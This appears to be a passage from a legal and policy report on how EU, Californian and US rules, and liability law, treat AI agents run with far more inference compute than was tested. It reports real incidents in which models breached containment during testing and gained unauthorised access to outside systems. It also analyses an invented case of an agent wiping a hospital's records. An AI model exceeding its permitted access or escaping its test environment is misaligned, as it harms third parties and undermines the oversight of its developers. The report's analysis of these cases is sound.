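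Appendix 3.4 also requires that testers have compute budgets that allow for "sufficiently long" runs, parallel runs and repeats. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, which is barely enough for a single run of the month-long agents that Brown worries about.

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. The Code gives no figure, but a developer with a success curve can calculate one. If T is the capability threshold and success rises by g percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, the score at the evaluated budget should be below

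T − g × log10(largest expected budget / evaluated budget)

If the threshold is 50%, the score rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and customers use a hundred times the evaluated budget, the model has to score below 20% in the test. If the rise could plausibly be 20 points, it has to score below 10%. A developer that measured 20% would have no margin, even if it reported a comfortable distance from the threshold.

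### When a larger budget requires a new report

Before release, developers send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A developer could include a compute limit among these conditions, for example by stating that its justification no longer holds above 300 million tokens per task.

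Measure 7.6 gives the limit some force by requiring developers to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Examples include a stated condition coming about and a material change in the model's capabilities, for which the Code lists an "increase in inference compute" as a possible cause. The duty can therefore apply even without a new version of the model.

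The deadline for a new assessment depends on who makes the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment before offering the changed version to customers. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. A new high-compute mode probably falls under the stricter rule, although the Code doesn't settle whether raising a token cap counts as changing the model. When a customer runs the model in a loop and uses more compute, the developer's time starts only once it learns of this.

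For a developer's most capable models, the Code also requires an updated report at least every six months. One of the few exceptions is for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. The Code lists access to computational power among a model's affordances, so a developer that has greatly raised its customers' compute budgets would struggle to claim this exception.

Google released its upgraded Deep Think to subscribers before publishing any safety results for it, but this does not prove a breach of the Code. If the upgrade had materially undermined Google's earlier justification, the Code would have required a new assessment before release. Even then, the public might have seen little of it, because the report goes to the AI Office and developers publish a summary only as far as the risks make it necessary. Developers may also send the full report up to 15 business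 days late if they supply an interim version and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith.

The AI Office should learn much more than readers of a model card do. Developers must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and what resources the testers had, which should reveal the inference budget they tested, a detail published cards often omit. They must also report changes to the wider risk landscape, such as scaling laws that point to new ways of improving models. The Code's definition of a scaling law includes the relationship between performance and inference compute, so a success rate that rises steeply with inference compute could belong in the report.

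Developers must also monitor their models after release. The Code's suggested methods include watching software repositories, running public leaderboards and analysing usage data in ways that protect privacy. Independent testers should get free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. This access should be "adequate", but the Code doesn't specify a number of tokens. A tester with free access to only 10 million tokens per attempt could repeat the developer's test but could not test the model with more tokens.

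### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the signatories by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may treat the commitments they have carried out as a reason to reduce a fine. Other developers must show in other ways that they comply, perhaps by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. But under the Code's own terms, following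 it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A non-signatory could point out that Article 55 never mentions inference compute. The Commission would probably answer that an evaluation can't reflect the state of the art if it leaves out a factor that every signatory has agreed to consider. No court has ruled on the question.

Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A customer can already run such a model with much more inference compute than was tested, even though the developer doesn't yet have to meet any of these duties for it.

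### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

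The power to evaluate matters most for inference compute, because the Commission could choose its own budget instead of accepting the developer's. It could run a few hacking tasks at a billion tokens and compare the results with those in the Model Report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover how developers must give access and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

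Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received requests, most of which weren't already in informal contact with the office.

The AI Office then asked about two sets of incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation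 and monitoring of how models are used.

The Commission gave more detail in November. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it had asked the two companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Although these questions don't directly concern inference budgets, OpenAI's models had used a lot of inference compute to get internet access, so an honest account of what the company changed might well include how it now contains large runs.

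The investigation has also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, since under them a model's life starts with its main training run and developers are expected to assess its risks from then on.

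Whether the Act applies before a model's release matters for any duty to test at larger inference budgets, because such a duty would move the longest and riskiest runs into that period. The lawyers say the Act doesn't apply then. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### The one-third line for modified models

Someone who modifies another company's model can legally become its provider. Under the guidelines, this applies only to modifications that lead to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative threshold is met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

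For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations of further training. Suppose the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the modifier would have to train the model on more than 8 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A security firm that trained it on a billion tokens of hacking examples would use about 1/8,000 of that amount.

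Many firms that modify a model don't know how much compute its developer used. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is only a third of the line in the example, so a modifier has a reason to ask the developer how much compute it actually used.

Inference compute doesn't normally count towards the threshold, because the guidelines define training compute as compute that contributes to the model and its parameters, and the parameters stay fixed during use. The security firm in the invented case could use a trillion tokens and its total would still be zero.

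Counting inference toward the threshold of 10^25 operations would make little difference. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the firm's billion tokens need about 4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/25,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold on inference alone, the firm would need 25 trillion tokens, which would cost about $25 million at $1 per million tokens.

The one exception is that if a firm uses a model to write training examples and doesn't publish them, the guidelines count the compute spent writing them, including the compute spent on examples it discards. A firm that had the model write a trillion tokens of hacking attempts and then trained it on the best ones would have to count the compute for all the attempts, which in this example would be only 4% of the threshold.

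Under the rule, a firm can therefore become legally responsible for a small improvement made through training, yet remain a customer after a much larger one made through extra inference. At the exchange rate that Ruiloba Portilla measured, a third more training compute improves a model about as much as 1.5 times the inference budget, while a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to about 27 times the training compute. This gap is wide enough that the comparison would hold even if the rate were substantially wrong, unless the model reaches a plateau.

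### Whether the wider test could reach a deployer

The one-third threshold is only an indication, so the security firm can't be certain that it is safe. A regulator might argue that the firm has significantly changed the model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute it used for training. The guidelines call fine-tuning one way of modifying a model, which implies that there are others. They also justify the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of a large modification. The developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of a scaffold that a customer keeps private either.

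The rest of the text makes this reading difficult. Raising the inference budget does not change the model, and the guidelines suggest that control over the parameters, which an API customer lacks, may be important in deciding who has modified it. When a company builds a model into a larger product, the guidelines treat it as the provider of an AI system and leave the duties for the model with the original developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it ties to the one-third threshold.

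A deployer that only runs a model with more inference compute is therefore very unlikely to become a provider of the model. A system builder that adds an elaborate scaffold and some fine-tuning is probably only slightly more likely to become one. The Code supports this division of responsibility because it makes increased inference compute a reason for the original developer to update its report.

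The Commission could change its approach without new legislation. In its guidelines, it describes the one-third threshold as forward-looking and promises a review as technology changes. But adding inference compute to the total would catch companies with heavy ordinary traffic long before it caught an attacker with one target. A test based on measured increases in dangerous abilities would fit the rule's purpose better.

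It would also need lighter consequences. A firm that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, although the Act generally limits modifiers' duties to the modification. That is a large increase for a security company that previously had almost no duties under the Act.

A weaker model may become dangerous only when it is run with heavy inference. If its training took less than 10^25 operations, the Act doesn't presume systemic risk. The Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, so results obtained with a large inference budget could support a designation. The duties would then fall on the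 model's developer, not on the customer who paid for the inference.

### What deployers have to do

Most of the AI Act's duties on deployers concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. Deployers of these systems must follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system, keep logs and report serious incidents. Cornelißen notes that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2027 and 2028. For now, companies that use AI mainly have transparency duties, such as disclosing that a video is a deepfake.

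A deployer's duty to follow instructions could eventually make a compute limit binding. If a company sold a high-risk system with instructions that capped each task at 300 million tokens, a deployer that removed the cap would break the law. This would work only for high-risk uses where the seller chose to state a limit.

The security firm's agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The most obvious reason to classify it as high-risk would be that it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but according to the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. Because the firm built its own scaffold, it may be the provider of an AI system as well as its deployer. But a provider whose system isn't high-risk has few duties, and they don't include testing for dangerous capabilities.

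The rules give some help to companies that build on a developer's model. The developer must give them enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The evaluated budget would be an obvious detail to include, though the Act doesn't specifically require it. A builder can also file a complaint if it believes a developer has broken the rules, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for such companies. If the security firm found that the model became far more dangerous at a billion tokens, it could report this to the AI Office as well as to the developer.

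### What hosts have to do

The AI Act has no category for companies that rent out computing power. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's online repository is still the model's provider, and the repository's owner is not. Offering a model through a cloud service counts as putting it on the market, but the duties normally stay with the developer. A cloud company takes on duties if it also acts in a role the Act regulates, for example by training its own model or selling an AI product under its own name.

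Other European laws apply to hosts but don't fill this gap. The NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to secure their own systems and report significant incidents. The Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they store or transmit. If running a model makes a host such an intermediary, which is open to dispute, a law requiring hosts to read every customer's prompts would be hard to defend, while a duty to count tokens per account would be easier.

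Developers' duties are harder to meet because hosts have none. A signatory must monitor its model after release, but when a cloud company serves the model, the usage records may stay with that company. The Code recognises the importance of cooperation between companies in the supply chain but does not oblige hosts to cooperate. For example, Anthropic's contract with Amazon determines whether Anthropic can learn that an Amazon customer used a billion tokens on one task.

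US federal law places no general duty on hosts to check inference use either. The export rule of November 2026 concerns companies headquartered in China, not heavy users in general.

### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but not the operations customers use to run the model. The example model, at 3 × 10^25 operations, would be subject to Article 55 in Europe but not to SB 53.

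Under SB 53, a covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but these large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

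A developer could therefore decide for itself whether a higher token cap or a new high-compute mode is a substantial modification. A customer's decision to use more compute would not trigger a report under any natural reading, because the developer hasn't released anything. The law also doesn't require the report to state the compute budget used in testing.

SB 53 may still indirectly affect inference testing, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promised in its framework to test hacking at a billion tokens, California's attorney general could enforce that promise, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Google DeepMind's promise to "seek to apply" appropriate inference compute would be much harder to enforce, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

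New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's definitions and also ties new reports to new or substantially modified models. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Fines could reach $250,000 per violation per day. Neither the board nor the fines depend on inference compute, but a permanent board could set testing budgets and revise them as prices fall, if Congress gave it that power.

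### Duties in the invented case

Suppose the developer trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, signed the Code and tested the model's hacking ability at 10 million tokens. The security firm then runs the model as an agent for a billion tokens, without training it further, and the agent wipes a hospital's records in the EU. The AI Act did not require the firm to test its agent for dangerous capabilities first, and the host had no duty to notice the run.

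The developer has to report the incident once it learns that its model was involved. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer would also have to consider whether the run had undermined its reasons for releasing the model. Liability law determines who would compensate the hospital.

The table lists each party's duties. The California column shows those that would apply if the model had instead taken more than 10^26 operations to train and the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million.

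| Actor | EU | California | Effect of using a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents; under the Code, match attackers' elicitation and keep a safety margin | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new and substantially modified models; report critical incidents | EU: must update its Model Report if the larger budget materially undermines its justification. California: no automatic effect |
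| Developer of an open-weight model | The same, because the open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk | The same | The same, but it may never learn of the run |
| Security firm | Few duties, unless its system is high-risk or its further training exceeds 10^25 operations | None under SB 53 | None |
| Compute host | None under the AI Act for renting out chips or serving another company's model | None under SB 53 | None |

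## Who would pay if harm followed

If the security firm's agent accidentally damages a stranger's systems, the firm is the most likely to have to pay. The developer may have to share the cost if it should have expected customers to use such a large compute budget. The host will probably owe nothing unless it ignored a clear warning. These are predictions, because the law is unsettled. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents, finds no established doctrine for their failures. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

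Suppose a software supplier hires the security firm to attack its network as a test. The firm runs its agent for a billion tokens, a hundred times the evaluated budget. The agent finds a password for a hospital that uses the supplier's software, logs in and wipes the hospital's records. The hospital spends $4 million rebuilding its systems and loses $6 million in income from cancelled operations. A patient is injured because doctors can't see a note about the patient's allergy. Neither the hospital nor the patient has a contract with the firm, the developer or the host.

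### Negligence

To prove negligence, the hospital would have to show that a defendant owed it a duty to take reasonable care, breached that duty and so caused its loss. The loss must also have been foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of loss.

Liability depends a lot on how precisely the defendant had to foresee the harm. The developer could not have known that an agent would wipe a particular hospital's records, but it could have known that a model good at hacking would get into more systems with more compute, including some it had no permission to enter. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, accepts that foreseeability at this general level can establish some duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide the fault among several parties.

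The firm is the easiest party to sue because it wrote the scaffold, set the budget and could have stopped the run. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The firm therefore couldn't defend itself there by saying that it did not choose each of the agent's thousands of steps, but the hospital would still have to prove its case.

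Security firms are paid to try things nobody has tried, so running an untested setting isn't careless in itself, but running one on live systems without precautions probably is. A careful firm would have blocked the agent from every address outside the supplier's network, required a person to approve deletions, and paused the agent at the tested compute budget to check what it was doing.

For the developer, a court might compare the cost of a larger test with the harm it could have prevented. In a common formula, a defendant is careless if

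P × L > B

where P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the cost of the precaution. Twenty hacking attempts at a billion tokens each would cost about $20,000 at $1 per million tokens. If the results led the developer to warn customers or cap their budgets, and this cut the chance of a $10 million loss by more than 0.2 percentage points, the test would be worth its price. Staff time and delay would raise B, but the developer has thousands of customers, which raises P.

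*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue that the usefulness of AI agents outweighs even large risks. That is a weak defense for not running a test, because the developer could have run it and still sold the model. Following competitors' testing practices would not be a complete defense either. The paper notes that accepted professional practice has to stand up to "logical scrutiny", and testing at only 10 million tokens might not.

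A developer might fear that a larger test would create evidence against it. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that courts accept a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as proof of what it knew or could foresee. But negligence also covers what a defendant should have known, so avoiding the test protects the developer only partly. Publishing the inference budget it had tested would strengthen the developer's defence and weaken that of a firm that ignored the figure.

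The host owes the hospital little if it only rented out chips or served the model. Its legal position would be much worse if its classifier had flagged the run and an employee had let it continue. This gives hosts a reason not to monitor runs. Lawmakers who want hosts to monitor heavy use could remove that reason by shielding hosts from liability if they make reasonable checks in good faith.

Even a strong negligence claim may not recover the full $10 million. American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so the hospital would have to argue that wiping its records damaged its property and that the lost income followed from that damage. *Agents of Chaos* also mentions unjust enrichment, under which a company must give up profits it earned unfairly at someone else's expense. The run brought in only about $1,000 in token fees, so the hospital would recover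 very little this way.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It covers products first sold or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to pass laws implementing it. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its law, victims there generally can't use the directive against a private company.

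A model first sold in November 2026 seems to stay under the old 1985 directive on product liability, however many tokens customers run it with in 2027, unless the developer substantially modifies it. That directive left it unclear whether software was a product. For newer models, the recitals (the explanatory opening paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) make clear that software is a product, even when customers reach it only through the cloud. They also treat AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt only if nobody supplies it commercially.

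Only people can claim under the directive, not organisations. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. The injured patient could therefore claim, but the hospital would have to rely on national negligence law to recover any of its $10 million.

The patient could probably sue both the firm and the developer. Someone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer under the directive, so the firm is likely to be the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer the manufacturer of a component. Each can be liable for the full amount. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the firm's agent, as it might if the firm had built an elaborate scaffold that didn't restrict where the agent could go. The developer would not have this defence if the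 firm had only run the developer's own agent with a high compute budget.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into use, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't cover, and raises the risk or creates a new hazard.

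Read literally, this might cover a customer who only raises the inference budget, since a hundred times the compute can change a model's performance and raise the risk, and the developer's risk assessment may have stopped at 10 million tokens. Under that reading, a developer could shift liability to its customers by leaving large budgets out of its assessment. Courts also have good reason to reject it because the customer used a control that the developer supplied and left the model as it was. Raising a setting is better described as use, while further training or removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is much closer to modification.

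If the larger budget counts as use, the patient has to show that the model lacked the safety the public can rightly expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. A budget that the developer sells at its ordinary price is foreseeable. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so publishing a compute limit would help the developer less here than in a negligence case, though enforcing the limit would help more.

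Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after sale, but they lose this defence if the cause is software within their control or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. A developer that serves its own model therefore keeps this responsibility for as long as it sells access. With an open-weight model, the developer may lose control of each copy once someone downloads it.

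A developer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, and the directive makes no exception for tests that were too expensive. This defence would be weak if a $1,000 run would have revealed the danger, but stronger if the danger appeared only after an agent had run for months.

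A host that merely distributes someone else's model pays only if it fails to name its supplier or a liable company in the EU within a month of the victim's request. A host that sells the model under its own brand takes on a manufacturer's liability. A host that brings an American model to the European market might also count as an importer and be liable alongside the developer. A company that only rents out chips fits none of these categories.

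### Deliberate misuse

Now suppose that a criminal bought the billion tokens and wiped the hospital's records on purpose. The criminal is liable, but the hospital may never find them, or the criminal may have no money. The hospital would therefore seek compensation from the developer and the host. Their main defence would be intervening cause, which is a later, independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to use this defence when a user has deliberately got around a model's safeguards.

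The defence is weaker when the later act is the danger that the defendant should have guarded against. A developer that tests for hacking because it fears criminals can hardly argue that criminal misuse was unforeseeable. It would do better to argue that its safeguards were reasonable. That argument also depends on the inference budget, because safeguards that hold against twenty attempts may fail against twenty thousand.

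Under the EU directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. But they also describe reasonably foreseeable use in terms of lawful behaviour, so a developer could argue that its model doesn't have to be safe for criminals. An injured patient would have to show that the weak safeguards were the defect.

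Laws against hacking don't cover accidents well because they mostly deal with what someone did knowingly. Hugging Face's chief executive said OpenAI had "no malicious intent" when its models broke into the company's systems during testing, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 may be hard to apply to someone who negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system.

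Two lawsuits in California over the break-in will test these ideas. A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer crime law, which requires that a defendant acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", Bot Mutiny reports. The state's attorney general sued on 16 November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*), relying instead on public nuisance and unfair competition. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

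In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn investigators against calling the agents "rogue". They argue that the word directs attention to the model's behaviour and away from management's decisions, which helps the company's defence. The cases could clarify what a developer should foresee, but they are less likely to show how to divide fault between a developer and a customer, because OpenAI both built and ran the models.

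### What contracts can and cannot change

Companies use contracts to decide in advance who will bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other. AWS's terms and developers' disclaimers already shift responsibility to customers. JPMorgan's terms make clients bear losses caused by their own AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

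Such terms don't bind the hospital, which never agreed to them. Suppose a court holds the firm and the developer jointly liable for the full $10 million, and the firm has promised to indemnify the developer. The hospital can collect everything from the developer, which then claims it back from the firm. If the firm has only $2 million in assets and insurance, the developer loses the other $8 million. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what the injured person receives.

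Rules on permitted use also have a limited effect. If the developer's terms forbid attacks on systems without their owners' consent, the firm has broken its contract, and the developer has a stronger claim against it. The hospital could still argue that the developer plainly expected such attacks and did little to enforce its rule.

### Proposed liability laws

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules and a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Without new rules, organisations such as the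 hospital have to rely on each member state's national laws.

The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems in the United States, including claims for defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer, but that would be worth little if the developer was a foreign maker of an open-weight model. The bill would also bar developers from imposing unreasonable liability limits on deployers.

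The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state bill that treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. This wording is better than the EU's for inference budgets, because a developer couldn't benefit from leaving a predictable use out of its risk assessment. Each party would pay damages according to its contribution to the harm, and the bill would void contracts that pass a developer's liability to other businesses.

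Other bills would protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield developers from liability if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the bill. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that it covers only "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The hospital's case is far too small to qualify, but a much larger attack with the same model might. Any such law should at least require developers to publish the inference budgets they tested, because customers need that information to take reasonable precautions.

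### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Many lawyers and economists argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent it, and nobody wastes money on more expensive precautions. In its model bill, the Future of Life Institute partly justifies holding developers liable this way, pointing to their ability to test and safeguard the underlying model.

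Developers have an advantage in testing because one test can serve all their customers, but a test only reveals the danger and doesn't prevent it. In the accident, the easiest way to protect the hospital was for the firm to block its agent from outside addresses, which might have taken an engineer an hour. The developer couldn't do this because it didn't know which systems the firm had permission to attack.

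Putting all the liability on either company would leave the other with too little reason to take care. It makes more sense to hold the firm mainly responsible for how it ran the agent, and the developer responsible for dangers it could have found and didn't disclose. The hospital has some responsibility too, because it could have kept backups. The EU directive lets courts reduce compensation when an injured person's own negligence contributed to the harm, and many national laws have similar rules.

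The argument for holding the cheapest preventer liable is also weaker when that party can't pay for the harm. A firm with $2 million can't lose more than that, so the threat of a $10 million judgment gives it no more reason to be careful than the threat of a $2 million one. Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers charged more for runs that use far more compute than was tested. When misuse is deliberate, the person who could prevent the harm most cheaply wants to cause it, so the case for holding developers and hosts liable is stronger.

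### Proving that the extra compute mattered

The hospital may have trouble showing that the extra compute caused its loss. Let p₁ be the chance of the harm at the evaluated budget and p₂ the chance at the budget the firm used. If every run that would do harm at the smaller budget would also do harm at the larger one, the share of harmful runs that needed the extra compute is

1 − p₁/p₂

American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. By that standard, the extra compute counts as the cause of a harm only if it more than doubled the risk.

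| Chance of harm at evaluated budget | Chance of harm at budget used | Share of harmful runs that needed the extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |

In the last row, the hospital would probably fail to prove that the larger budget caused the loss. It might have a better claim that the model was already dangerous at the budget the developer tested.

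A log of the run would be far better evidence than these averages. If the agent wiped the records after 6 million tokens, the extra compute did not cause the harm. If it wiped them after 700 million tokens of one continuous run, the harm occurred at a level of compute that the developer never tested. The log is harder to interpret if the agent made a hundred separate attempts, because each attempt stayed within the evaluated budget and only the number of attempts was untested.

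To win a negligence claim over a missing test, the hospital also has to prove that the test would have changed the outcome. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the danger, an 80% chance that the developer would then have acted, and a 70% chance that its action would have stopped the firm. The chance of all three is only about 45%. A claimant under the EU directive has an easier task, because liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the developer ran a particular test. If a defect or its link to the harm is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the claimant only has to show that it is likely.

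Victims can record what an agent did to their systems, but not how much compute it used. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions, yet did not know which model had taken them until OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A court would need a figure for the inference compute the models used, so OpenAI's statement that they used a lot would not be enough.

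The firm, the developer and the host may have that number, but perhaps not for long. Amazon keeps Claude Fable traffic for up to 30 days, while a victim under the EU directive has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence it holds, and must presume the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. They can also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires. Neither rule clearly helps the victim when a firm has deleted token records that no law required it to keep.

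Lawmakers could require firms to keep, for three years, a short record of the model version, the settings, the running token count, and the time and type of each action. The record wouldn't need to include prompts, so it would reveal much less than the traffic that hosts now store. A careful firm would also want to keep one because it could show that the harm happened within the tested compute budget, which would strengthen the firm's claim against the developer.
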